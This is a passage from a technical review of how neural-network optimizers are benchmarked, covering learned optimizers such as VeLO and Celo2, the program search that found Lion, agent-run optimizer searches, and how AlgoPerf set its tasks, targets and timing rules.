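| NAdam | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, planned for the full time | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the time | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.74 |

Untuned Adam was much faster on training loss, which VeLO was built to reduce. The last row is the fairer comparison, because the Adam variants also finished their schedules early. VeLO's results also depended on the planned number of steps. With the shorter plan, it reached the training target for click prediction but missed the one for molecules, and with the longer plan it did the reverse. Rezk and colleagues therefore reject the claim that VeLO needs no tuning.

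VeLO's validation results are much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that VeLO takes longer per step and reduces the training loss less, which can help on new data. When they counted steps instead of seconds, VeLO's validation score fell to 0.39 with the full plan, below Adam's 0.50, but was 0.59 with the shorter plan.

The ImageNet validation target of 71.0% accuracy was also loose, since the tuned AdamW runs by Dahl and colleagues averaged 77.4%. VeLO's final accuracy was 72.9%, against 66.2% to 71.4% for the default baselines, and a run with optimized hyperparameters reached 77.5%. VeLO was a good choice for someone unwilling to tune at all, but these results are no reason to prefer it to a tuned optimizer on ImageNet.

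Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLOdrome "may be unrealistically easy", and the contrast with AlgoPerf supports this. But only two of the four tasks they used were among VeLO's original six, so they didn't retest its results on translation, speech or Vision Transformers. Metz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Learned optimizers in 2026

More recent work has gone back to tiny tasks, with better results. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks with 8-by-8-pixel pictures. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights without becoming unstable, and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO.

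Celo2 works partly because its network has less to learn. VeLO's network has to set the size of every step, and those sizes can differ by a factor of a million between weight matrices. Celo2 rescales its network's output to a standard size and leaves the learning rate and schedule to the user. It also uses Muon's matrix calculation, and AdamW for some of the weights. Moudgil and colleagues found that both additions improved results on a smaller language model, so part of Celo2's success comes from Muon. An earlier version that also learned the schedule didn't generalize to large tasks.

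The 1.3-billion-weight run used only 10 tokens per weight, half the Chinchilla amount. It shows that an optimizer developed on tiny tasks can work on a model a million times larger, but it is weaker evidence about long training runs.

In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a learned optimizer on longer inner runs. If every inner run started from a new model, most of the effort would go to early training, so they often resumed from the lowest-loss point of an earlier run. They also had the optimizer imitate an established one at first, which kept the longer runs stable.

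This method, when applied to Celo2, beat tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon had the lowest loss. The largest model was trained on about 8 tokens per weight, compared with 20 for the smaller ones, so the change in ranking may not be due to size alone. Still, someone who tested only the two smaller models would have picked the wrong winner for the largest.

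*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that was trained on 160-step runs and worked in language model runs of 100,000 steps. The main comparison was with Adam and two forms of SGD, so it doesn't show whether the optimizer can compete with Muon.

### How a program search found Lion

Researchers can also search for an ordinary formula. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Their search began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each turn, it picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a small random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

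Each test took less than 20 minutes on one chip. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because the rest were equivalent to programs it had already tried. Including repeats, the search used about 3,000 TPU-days. The final tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large as the search tasks.

Chen and colleagues observed that the best program's score on the small tasks kept rising while its score on a task about 500 times larger began to fall, which they call meta-overfitting. It started about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, those in which meta-overfitting started later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task.

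They required each promising program to beat the baseline on a task 10 times as large as the original before testing it on one 100 times as large. This eliminated most weak programs before the tests that used the most compute. Each stage also required a fresh run, which helped remove programs that had won the first test by luck.

Next, they simplified the winning program by removing steps that made little difference. The result was Lion:

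u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g
w ← w − η · (u + λ · w)

The symbols mean the same as in AdamW's formula. The sign function turns every entry into 1 or −1, so all weights move by the same amount before weight decay. The winning program also contained an inverse sine and a limit on the gradient, which Chen and colleagues removed without loss of quality. A formula this short can contain fewer details that suit only the search tasks.

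Researchers still need a separate final test after filtering. A larger task used to choose between programs becomes part of the search, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of general ability. Chen and colleagues then tested Lion on many much larger tasks. Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of an 87-million-weight Vision Transformer to 77.4%, from 75.5% with AdamW. With strong data augmentation, the gain shrank to 0.65 points.

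Results on language models also suggest that small tests can mislead. Lion was 1.5× to 2× as fast as AdamW on two modest text datasets. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, it reached about the same loss as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although its average scores on later tests were slightly higher. In later comparisons, Lion did worse than the matrix-based optimizers. The search found a usable optimizer, which Google adopted for predicting clicks on search ads, but the large gains were limited to some tasks.

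The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) concludes that discovered optimizers need especially careful testing across model sizes, because their success depends on how closely the search tasks resemble the real task.

### Searches run by language-model agents

Language models can now propose and test optimizers. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), one agent had up to 20 chances to adjust the optimizer during a training run. Between runs, another agent improved the first agent's instructions, notes and library of code. The search used three small tasks: a CIFAR-10 classifier, a language model with 34 million weights, and a network that generates MNIST digits.

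The table gives results with Claude Opus 5.5 on those tasks and on three others kept out of the search. A score of 10 means the result was 10 standard deviations better than with the task's usual optimizer, where the standard deviation comes from five repeats with that optimizer.

| Stage of the search | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with no notes or library | 10.48 | 8.71 |
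| After generation 1 | 11.49 | 9.75 |
| After generation 3 | 13.91 | 7.51 |
| Final version | 14.33 | 8.23 |

The score on the search tasks rose throughout, but the held-out score peaked after the first generation. Lu and colleagues found that the first generation's notes were mostly general advice, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. Later notes contained more recipes for the three search tasks. The small difference between the first and last held-out scores means little because these scores are noisy. Accuracy on one task varied between repeats by more than three units on this scale.

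The result was much clearer in a second test, where Lu and colleagues ran the library's optimizer code unchanged, with no agent to adapt it. The code scored 9.71 on the search tasks but −21.80 on the held-out ones. Most of that failure came from a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, which reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% with the usual optimizer. The final version of the notes did help other models, improving the average held-out score with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1.

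In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used agents to search for a fixed formula. The agents wrote candidates in a restricted programming language, and a compiler rejected invalid ones before training. Successful candidates moved on to larger models, as in the search for Lion. Li and colleagues then used a longer training run to choose the winner, because the best candidate in short tests was not always the best later.

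The winner, RS-MR, is a variant of Muon that rescales each row of the momentum matrix before Muon's usual calculation, then reduces the update in blocks where it conflicts with recent gradients. The final test used a language model with 1.1 billion weights, trained for 3,000 steps on about 3.15 billion tokens. RS-MR reached a validation loss of 0.7984 bits per byte, compared with 0.8029 for Muon and 0.8984 for AdamW. Its loss was lower than Muon's at every check from step 250 onwards.

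The result shows that the formula still works on a model of this size and can compete with Muon early in training, but it doesn't establish a general speedup over Muon. The run used only about 3 tokens per weight, roughly a seventh of the Chinchilla amount. The main results give one score per optimizer, with no measure of variation between repeated runs. The final test also compared sixteen optimizers, including other candidates from the search, so it helped choose the winner it was meant to assess.

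Li and colleagues also used the same model, data, batch size and number of steps for every optimizer, but this doesn't ensure that each was tuned equally well. The lead over Muon is only 0.57%. By the rough relation between loss and computation that Qiu and colleagues use, this is worth about 12% more computation, and better tuning of Muon might close the gap. By the same relation, AdamW would need about nine times as much computation to match Muon, while carefully tuned comparisons found speedups over AdamW of at most 1.4×. The relation may not hold for such a short run, but such a large gap suggests that AdamW was poorly tuned.

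Li and colleagues themselves call for larger models, longer runs and more datasets before anyone claims that RS-MR is better in general.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the search from the final score more strictly. It has ten research projects, each with its own working code. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm, and can check its ideas with a quick test. The benchmark then runs the submitted code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scores the result with an evaluation the agent couldn't use.

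A benchmark score of 0.1 matches the project's original code, and 1 is the best possible result. The average score was 0.166 across 29 combinations of model and settings, including versions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, though many of those were only one or two thousandths below it. Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example through its loss function or update rule, averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that changed only settings such as run length and hyperparameters.

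The hidden final run shows whether an improvement survives longer training, but it uses the same project the agent worked on, so it can't show whether the new algorithm would help elsewhere. On a puzzle task, several agents raised the success rate from 17% to 100% by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of a solver's best moves. The improvement is real, but the method only works on tasks that have a solver to imitate.

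## How can you tell whether a task is hard and realistic enough?

Seven checks catch most of the problems that make a task a poor test of an optimizer, though no single score shows whether a task is good enough. Several of these checks use runs that a careful comparison needs anyway, such as tuned baselines and repeats with new random seeds.

| What to look for | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Headroom | Tune standard methods thoroughly and compare the results with those from an ordinary tuning budget |
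| Gaps larger than noise | Rerun each tuned method with new seeds and compare the gap between methods with the spread |
| A demanding target | Compare it with published results for the same model, data and training time |
| Realistic run length and batch size | Compare both with current practice, then double the run length and see whether the order holds |
| Current models and data | Repeat the comparison on a network and dataset that people now use |
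| A diverse suite | Look for one setting that does well on every task |
| A task that can be trained | Find a method that reliably reaches the target within the runtime budget |

### Headroom and noise

Nobody knows the best possible result on a task, so researchers can only estimate the headroom. One way is to count how many settings of a good standard optimizer reach the target. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025), in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, ran the same 200 NAdamW settings, spread over wide ranges, on all eight AlgoPerf tasks. The last column of the table gives the chance that 20 random draws from the 200 would include at least one that reaches the target.

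| Task | Settings that reached the target | Settings that also worked on another task | Chance of success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction | 24 | 14 | 92% |
| DeepSpeech, speech | 23 | 19 | 91% |
| Vision Transformer, images | 17 | 10 | 83% |
| Molecular properties | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Medical scans | 8 | 3 | 56% |
| Transformer, translation | 7 | 6 | 51% |
| Conformer, speech | 6 | 6 | 46% |
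| ResNet-50, images | 2 | 2 | 18% |

None of these targets is trivial, since at most 12% of the settings reached any one of them. If 150 of the 200 settings had reached a target, it would be too loose to separate good methods. A low count can also mean that the ranges were badly chosen, so it helps to look at the scores too. On ResNet-50, five random tries gave an error of 26.0%, while five settings chosen for their results on the other tasks reached 22.5%. Better tuning or a better method could therefore improve on the random tries by 3.5 points.

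Headroom is only useful if the gaps between methods are larger than the random variation between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds, and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is s√(2/n). A gap of d is twice its standard error when

n = 8s² / d²

*Fast Optimizer Benchmark* (Blauth, Bürger and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares three tuned optimizers on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each. Average accuracy was 77.29% for AdamW, 77.27% for SGD with momentum and 77.20% for AdamCPR, a variant of AdamW with different regularization. The reported spreads were 0.16 to 0.28 points. If these are standard deviations, confirming AdamW's 0.02-point lead over SGD would take about 1,100 runs of each. With three runs each, the gap would have to be about 0.4 points to meet the same standard.

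A very large gap between optimizers also needs checking. On Cora, a small task that sorts scientific papers into seven subjects, AdamW reached 80.6% accuracy and SGD 14.5%. Random guessing would score about 14%, so SGD seems not to have trained at all. SGD may be weak on this task, or the hyperparameter search may have left out the settings it needs. A wider search would help to tell which.

### Targets, run length and batch size

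Comparing a target with published results shows how demanding it is only if the model and training time are similar. Dahl and colleagues made this comparison for AlgoPerf. Their target for the Vision Transformer was an error of 22.69%, in runs of about 112 passes over ImageNet. In earlier work, the same network reached 23.5% in 90 passes and 21.5% in 150. A straight line between those two results gives about 22.8% at 112 passes, so the target is close to what the earlier work would suggest.

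The ResNet-50 target of 22.57% error is good but not the best possible. It is two points better than the 24.7% in the original ResNet paper, which would be an easy target today. A later recipe reached 21.9% in slightly less training time by using smaller images and stronger data augmentation, and another reached 20.2% in about 2.7 times the training time. A benchmark that fixes image size and augmentation can't fairly use either result as its target.

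Simple arithmetic is often enough to check run length and batch size. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 optimizers on ResNet-50, ViT-S (a small Vision Transformer), and a 60-million-weight version of the language model Llama. The Llama model was trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size, about 1.2 billion tokens. The dataset, WikiText-103, has only about 100 million words, so the model trained on the same text roughly ten times, which many large models don't do.

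The batches held 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. NVIDIA's large Muon runs used batches of 25 million tokens, about 190 times as many. With the smaller batches, the run takes about 9,200 steps, and the 2,000-step learning rate warmup takes up more than a fifth of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present the model as a stand-in for the architecture of larger ones, not for their behaviour at full size. Training this model is a reasonable way to test whether an optimizer can train a language model at all, a test plain SGD failed, but it gives weaker evidence about which of several good optimizers would do best in a long run.

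Small models also make some memory problems easy to miss. In *OmniOpt*, a survey and benchmark published in July 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues measured how much memory optimizers need for their running statistics. On a model with 60 million weights, SOAP needed 0.7 GB and AdamW 0.2 GB, and either fits easily on a modern GPU. With 1 billion weights, SOAP needed 29.3 GB and AdamW 5.0 GB. A test that never runs short of memory can't measure a benefit noted in *Navigating LLM Valley*, that an optimizer with lower memory use may allow larger batches or longer texts.

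### How well does a small task predict the order on a large one?

A small task is a good proxy if it puts optimizers in nearly the same order as the large task. The Kendall correlation measures this by looking at every pair of optimizers:

Kendall correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

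Suppose optimizers A, B, C, D and E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the small task and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the large one. Two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E) change order and the other eight don't, so the correlation is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Five optimizers can finish in 120 different orders, and 14 of those give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce agreement at least this good 11.7% of the time. With ten optimizers, the figure drops to 0.8%, so a convincing test needs more than a handful of methods. Even when the correlation is high, the small and large tasks can have different winners. Here, someone who relied on the small task would choose A, although B is better on the large one.

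*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a real comparison of this size, though it ranks five hyperparameter settings rather than optimizers. It compares the rankings on two language models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, that learn to solve mathematics problems. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.80, which random rankings would match or beat 4.2% of the time. But learning rates above 0.000005 could look promising on the small model and cause overfitting on the large one, so a high overall correlation can still hide a mistake about the setting a user most needs to get right.

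*OmniOpt* covers enough optimizers for a stronger test. Li, Pan and colleagues first compared 24 optimizers on language models that read 256 tokens at a time. They then moved 12 of them to a harder test with 32,000 tokens at a time and a better dataset. Their published scores give these correlations for the 12 optimizers:

| Proxy | Larger or harder task | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million weights, 32,000 tokens | 1 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | 0.68 |
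| 1 billion weights, 256 tokens | 1 billion weights, 32,000 tokens | −0.12 |

The long-text models in both rows are standard Transformers. A model a third of the size predicted the order of the optimizers fairly well when the rest of the setup was the same. A full-size model trained on short texts didn't predict it at all. So for these optimizers, a realistic setup mattered more than a large model.

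The correlation of −0.12 has more than one cause. Only the long-text runs used weight decay and gradient clipping, and the datasets differed too. When choosing the 12 optimizers, Li, Pan and colleagues also favoured those that had done well on short texts, which tends to lower the correlation because the remaining methods are more alike.

APOLLO, which saves memory by compressing its statistics, had the clearest change in rank. It was the best of 24 optimizers on short texts at 1 billion weights, but the worst of the 12 tested on long texts. In a separate test that changed the text length but kept the same dataset and model design, APOLLO's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 13.53 to 35.40, while AdamW's rose from 14.48 to 21.87. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that gradients become more complex with longer texts, so compression loses more information. The amount of training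 may have differed between the two lengths, but the gap is large.

The choice of score can also change which optimizer ranks first. Across eight combinations of architecture and model size, SOAP had the lowest perplexity on long texts in seven, but the best average on common-sense and reasoning tests in only three.

### Changing the network or the dataset

*OmniOpt* also tests 26 optimizers on CIFAR-100 with three image networks. ResNet-50 uses convolutions, DeiT-S is a Vision Transformer, and CAFormer-S12 combines convolutions with attention. The table shows accuracy and rank for the top-ranked optimizer on each network and for AdamW. AdaBelief and Adan are variants of Adam.

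| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | CAFormer-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBelief | 80.53% (1st) | 70.66% (21st) | 83.56% (5th) |
| Muon | 75.25% (10th) | 77.38% (1st) | 84.43% (2nd) |
| Adan | 77.08% (6th) | 76.33% (2nd) | 84.89% (1st) |
| AdamW | 75.56% (7th) | 72.15% (10th) | 83.60% (4th) |

A different optimizer wins on each network, although the dataset is the same. AdaBelief leads Muon by more than five points on ResNet-50 and trails it by nearly seven on DeiT-S. The table doesn't give the spread between seeds, but these gaps are far larger than the seed spreads that Blauth and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100. A researcher who tested only on ResNet-50 could honestly report AdaBelief as a large improvement on AdamW, but a user who trained a Vision Transformer with it would get a slightly worse model than with AdamW.

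Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same optimizers on ImageNet with ViT-S, which has essentially the same design as DeiT-S, so the effect of the dataset can be separated from that of the network. For the 13 optimizers in both studies, the Kendall correlation between the rankings for DeiT-S on CIFAR-100 and ViT-S on ImageNet is 0.46. Between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, both on CIFAR-100, it is only 0.05. The rankings therefore agreed moderately well across datasets for the same kind of network, but there was almost no agreement between the two kinds of network on CIFAR-100. Muon ranked first with the Vision Transformer on both datasets.

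The comparison across networks by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They tried five learning rates for each optimizer on ViT-S, then used each optimizer's best rate on ResNet-50 and Llama without retuning. A poor result on those networks may only mean that the learning rate didn't suit them. Several optimizers, including SGD, were unstable or failed on ResNet-50 with the planned loss function, so the researchers used a different loss function for those optimizers. SGD has a long record of training ResNets well, so the settings are more likely than the optimizer to have caused its problems here.

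The tuning on ViT-S was also incomplete. RMSProp, AdaBelief and LARS each reached their best accuracy at the lowest or highest learning rate tried, so a wider range might have improved their results. Readers can check any such comparison for best values at the edge of a range, which suggest that the search stopped too soon.

Researchers can sometimes adjust a proxy to make it more reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small language models to rank mixtures of training text for larger ones, in a study with more than 20,000 runs. At the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings, another measure of agreement, was below 0.75. Much lower learning rates improved it. The same adjustment would probably be a mistake in an optimizer test, because a very low learning rate hides differences in stability and speed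 between optimizers.

### Diversity within a suite

A suite of eight tasks is no better than one if the same setting is best on all eight. Dahl and colleagues defined a quantity, Φ(H), to measure how far this is from being the case. H is a set of hyperparameter settings for one optimizer. For a setting h and a workload w, val(w, h) is the validation error after a fixed number of steps, and val_H(w) is the lowest error that any setting in H reaches on w. The worst relative loss from using h everywhere is

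φ(h, H) = max over w of |val(w, h) − val_H(w)| / val_H(w)

and Φ(H) is the value for the best compromise:

Φ(H) = min over h in H of φ(h, H)

For example, suppose one setting has errors of 10% and 30% on two tasks, and a second setting has errors of 12% and 24%. The lowest errors are then 10% and 24%. The first setting matches the lowest error on the first task, but its error on the second task is 6/24, or 0.25, higher in relative terms. The second setting's error is 2/10, or 0.20, higher on the first task and matches the lowest on the second. Φ is therefore 0.20. If one setting were best on both tasks, Φ would be 0.

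Their search for one setting that suits all eight AlgoPerf tasks, described earlier, gave these values:

| Optimizer | Φ(H) |
|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.169 |
| AdamW | 0.195 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.230 |
| Heavy-ball (ordinary) momentum | 0.239 |

All four values are well above 0, so no fixed setting wins everywhere and the suite passes the test.

Φ has some weaknesses as a measure of diversity. It depends on the worst task, so seven near-identical tasks and one odd one could give a high value. It also depends on the units of the score. When Dahl and colleagues tuned the four optimizers with 200 settings each, the best losses on click prediction differed by only 2%, while the best error rates on the Conformer ranged from 7.8% to 13.3%. Click prediction could therefore need very different settings and still have little effect on Φ. Dahl and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so some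 of the measured loss is noise.

In the first results table, only three of the eight settings that worked on medical scans worked on any other task, while all six that worked on the Conformer also worked elsewhere. The tasks therefore differ but still have something in common. A benchmark needs both, because results on completely unrelated tasks would give no information about a new one.

### Can settings from some tasks work on another?

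Medapati and colleagues tested this by building eight lists of five NAdamW settings, leaving out a different task each time, and trying each list on the task left out. They built each list by repeatedly adding whichever of the 200 settings most reduced the average training time, with a penalty for each task that no setting on the list could train. For each setting, they used the median time over five repeats.

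| Method | Targets reached, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| List of five settings from the other seven tasks | 7 |
| Five learning rates with high weight decay | 2 |
| Five learning rates with low weight decay | 2 |
| Five tries by Vizier, an automatic tuning program | 2 |
| Older list built from small tasks | 0 |

On most tasks, five settings from the list did as well as at least 15 random tries. The five settings had no clear advantage on translation or click prediction, perhaps because no other task in the suite is much like either one. Translation was also the only task where the list failed, reaching a BLEU score of 30.4 against a target of 30.8.

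Metz and colleagues chose the settings in the older list using a large collection of small tasks. The list missed all eight AlgoPerf targets, which is some of the most direct evidence that tuning on small tasks may not transfer. It missed the click prediction target by less than 0.1%, but its error on ResNet-50 was 27.9%, more than five points above the target. Medapati and colleagues think the difference in scale is the most plausible cause of the failure, but the older list was also built to lower training loss, while AlgoPerf targets measure performance on new data.

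A closer fit to the known tasks can make results on new ones worse. With four settings per list, the step-by-step method reached seven of the eight left-out targets. Medapati and colleagues also searched every possible combination of four settings and chose the one that did best on the seven known tasks, but those lists reached only five targets. This kind of overfitting also affects searches for new optimizers, and leaving out whole tasks is a good way to detect it.

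They also built a final list from all eight tasks and tried it on altered versions, which AlgoPerf's designers had chosen partly because the alterations tended to change which NAdamW settings worked best. The list reached seven of eight targets. It missed on a Vision Transformer with its normalization layers moved, where its best error was 26.9% and the target was 24.7%. Other tuned settings had already reached 24.7% when the target was set, so the failure points to a weakness in the list and not to an impossible task.

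Passing or failing can still depend on very small differences in score. The list built without the medical scan task reached that task's target with a similarity score of 0.72380, just above the required 0.72365. The final list, which was built using that task, missed the target. A count of targets reached is easier to interpret alongside the scores.

### What are small tasks good for?

Blauth and colleagues argue for small tasks, and built their Fast Optimizer Benchmark for people who are still developing an optimizer and need quick results. Its eight tasks, which range from handwritten digits to translation, take less than a day in total on one machine with four GPUs. The smallest tasks take a minute on one GPU, and translation takes six hours on four.

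One translation run uses as much GPU time as 144 runs of the CIFAR-100 task. A researcher could use that time to test 12 learning rates with 12 seeds each, which would show noise and sensitivity to the learning rate much more clearly than a single large run. Mistakes in the code also show up within minutes on the small task. Groups with one or two GPUs may only be able to tune small tasks properly, and a well-tuned small comparison is better evidence than a large one with a poorly tuned baseline.

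In one experiment, Blauth and colleagues gave each of three optimizers 250 tuning trials on each of four small tasks. This took about 165 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,400 for an experiment with the full suite. They estimate the carbon emissions at 18 kg for the small tasks and 260 kg for the full suite. They also train for a fixed number of passes over the data and report the final score, so even a weak early version of an optimizer gets a result its developer can learn from.

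Smaller benchmarks, including DeepOBS, don't establish how well their results agree with those of larger benchmarks such as AlgoPerf. The evidence from *OmniOpt* suggests that the agreement will vary from task to task.

A small task can still show that an optimizer runs correctly, or that it is better for people who train that kind of small model. It can also test an explanation for an optimizer's advantage, for example by checking whether the advantage disappears when the batch size changes. And it can disprove a general claim with one counterexample, as the CIFAR-10 retest by Choi and colleagues and the altered Wide ResNet did.

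A small task alone can't establish that a new optimizer will be 1.4× as fast on a large language model. If the task's rankings of at least ten or so optimizers have already matched those on large models, it can support a prediction about how the new optimizer will rank. Measuring the size of the speedup still requires runs on a large model.

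## How did AlgoPerf choose its tasks, targets and rules?

AlgoPerf's fixed rules include many of these checks. MLCommons already ran MLPerf Training, the contest between computer systems in which LARS became standard. In its main division, entrants may use any hardware but must keep the training calculations mathematically equivalent to those of a reference program. The MLCommons Algorithms Working Group instead wanted a contest in which everyone uses the same computers and only the training algorithm changes.

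Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf as a competition to address a conflict of interest in ordinary research, where the people who introduce an optimizer usually also choose and tune the baselines. In a competition, all entrants tune their own methods to reach the same targets as fast as possible. Each entry serves as a baseline for the others, so baselines are less likely to be poorly tuned.

According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, AlgoPerf's two design principles are to isolate the training algorithm from everything else that affects speed and to favour methods that work on many kinds of task.

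### The eight workloads

The table gives the original tasks, with the validation targets and time limits from 2023.

| Task and dataset | Model | Metric | Target | Time limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-click prediction, Criteo 1TB | DLRM, a recommendation model | Loss (lower is better) | 0.12365 | 2.1 |
| Reconstructing medical scans, fastMRI | U-Net | Structural similarity (higher is better) | 0.7344 | 2.5 |
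| Classifying photographs, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Error | 22.57% | 17.5 |
| Classifying photographs, ImageNet | Vision Transformer | Error | 22.69% | 21.5 |
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | Conformer | Words wrong | 7.85% | 28.3 |
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | DeepSpeech | Words wrong | 11.62% | 25.7 |
| Predicting molecular properties, OGBG | Graph neural network | Mean average precision (higher is better) | 0.2810 | 5.1 |
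| German–English translation, WMT | Transformer | BLEU (higher is better) | 30.85 | 13.4 |

The tasks are varied and each counts for an eighth of the score, so it is hard to win with a method that suits only one kind of network. Dahl and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because it might need quite different methods. They also didn't include a language model, which Kasimbeg and colleagues list among the additions to a later version.

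None of the datasets is tiny. Criteo has about 4.2 billion training examples, and a typical run uses only about 60% of them, so a network cannot gain by memorising repeated examples. The translation data has 5.9 million sentence pairs, and the speech data has 960 hours of recordings. The molecular dataset has only about 350,000 examples, so overfitting can still matter there.

Computing time restricted how difficult the tasks could be. Dahl and colleagues aimed to keep the combined time limit for the eight tasks to 100 hours on one machine, but the limits in the table add up to about 116 hours, and a full evaluation needs many repeats.

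### Setting the targets

To avoid loose targets, Dahl and colleagues set each one at about the best score that standard methods could reach reliably, by the following procedure:

1. They took four common optimizers: AdamW, NAdamW, Nesterov momentum and heavy-ball momentum.
2. They ran 200 hyperparameter settings for each optimizer on each task, or 6,400 runs in all. Each run lasted 75% of the time limit.
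3. On each task, they picked the run with the best validation score and repeated it 20 times with new random seeds.
4. They used the median of the 20 validation scores as the target.

In step 2 they actually counted training steps, because the four optimizers take almost the same time per step.

The reruns reduce the effect of luck, since a target based on the single best of 800 runs could be unreachable. The median rerun score was slightly worse than the original winning score on all eight tasks.

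| Task | Winning optimizer | Original best score | Median of 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | NAdamW | 0.12361 | 0.12365 |
| Medical scans | Nesterov momentum | 0.7346 | 0.7344 |
| ResNet-50 | Heavy-ball momentum | 22.53% | 22.57% |
| Vision Transformer | NAdamW | 22.53% | 22.69% |
| Conformer | NAdamW | 7.78% | 7.85% |
| DeepSpeech | NAdamW | 11.40% | 11.62% |
| Molecular properties | Nesterov momentum | 0.2831 | 0.2810 |
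| Translation | NAdamW | 30.853 | 30.849 |

A median target is still strict, because the best setting from a very large search reached it in only half of the reruns. Entrants get a third more time than the target-setting runs had, but far fewer tuning runs.

The original rules also included a target on separate test data, which Dahl and colleagues set to the worst test score among the ten reruns that had reached the validation target. An entry's hyperparameters were to be selected by validation score, but its time was to be measured to the test target, so that a setting could not win merely by suiting the validation examples. Kasimbeg and colleagues dropped the test targets before the 2024 competition to simplify the evaluation.

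### How demanding were the targets?

The two ImageNet targets were close to what one would expect from earlier work with similar training times, as described in the previous section. Dahl and colleagues also compared the targets for the other six tasks with earlier results. Some of the AlgoPerf figures below differ from the targets above because the published results they are compared with used test data, or validation and test data combined.

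| Task | AlgoPerf | Published result | Differences in the published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction (loss) | 0.1249 | 0.1250 | Larger model, more than three times as much training |
| Medical scans (similarity) | 0.738 | 0.72 | Baseline U-Net from the dataset's creators |
| Molecular properties (precision) | 0.281 | 0.280 | Best of six baselines from the dataset's creators |
| Conformer (words wrong) | 4.7% | 2.7% | Much larger model, more training steps |
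| DeepSpeech (words wrong) | 6.8% | 5.15% | Much more training data |
| Translation (BLEU) | 30.7 | 31.3 to 32.4 | Changed attention mechanism |

The targets for clicks, medical scans and molecules were at least as strict as these published baselines. Specialised models had done better on the scans and molecules. The winner of a 2019 contest on the scans reached a similarity of 0.751 with a custom network, and a later model reached a precision of 0.301 on the molecules.

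The speech targets allow more errors than the published systems made, but those systems had advantages unrelated to the optimizer. Both used beam search, which considers several possible transcriptions before choosing one, while AlgoPerf's models take the most likely output at each point. These comparisons therefore don't show how much further an optimizer alone could reduce the error.

Dahl and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. They couldn't compare their procedure directly with another because they knew of no other general procedure for training an arbitrary network well. They also used some judgement, in several cases widening or moving a search space after looking at published results for similar tasks.

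Another limit of basing targets on standard methods is that a new optimizer gets no credit if it could reach a much lower error, because timing stops at the target. Dahl and colleagues suggest that later versions could use winning entries to set new targets.

### The same machine for everyone

AlgoPerf measures wall-clock time on a single server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, each with 16 GB of memory. It doesn't use step counts because entrants may decide what happens in a step, which would make the counts easy to manipulate.

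Fixing the machine also prevents entrants from gaining speed by adding processors. Entrants may tune on other computers, because tuning only compares settings of the same method, but the final timing must be done on the official system. They can't install faster low-level GPU code, since that would speed up any method. The clock stops during the regular validation checks, and entrants may not run training calculations in the background while it is stopped.

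Even wall-clock time can fail to reflect how much computation an optimizer needs if something else slows training down. On the click, scan and molecule tasks, preparing the next batch of data took longer than calculating the gradients and updates. SAM, which calculates two gradients per step, took about 7,600 seconds for a full run on the click task, almost exactly the same as AdamW. On ResNet-50, where the data arrived fast enough, SAM took about 118,000 seconds and AdamW about 63,000.

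Dahl and colleagues regard a few tasks limited by the speed of data preparation as realistic, but generally undesirable in a benchmark. A user who speeds up the data preparation would find a compute-heavy optimizer slower than expected from the benchmark results.
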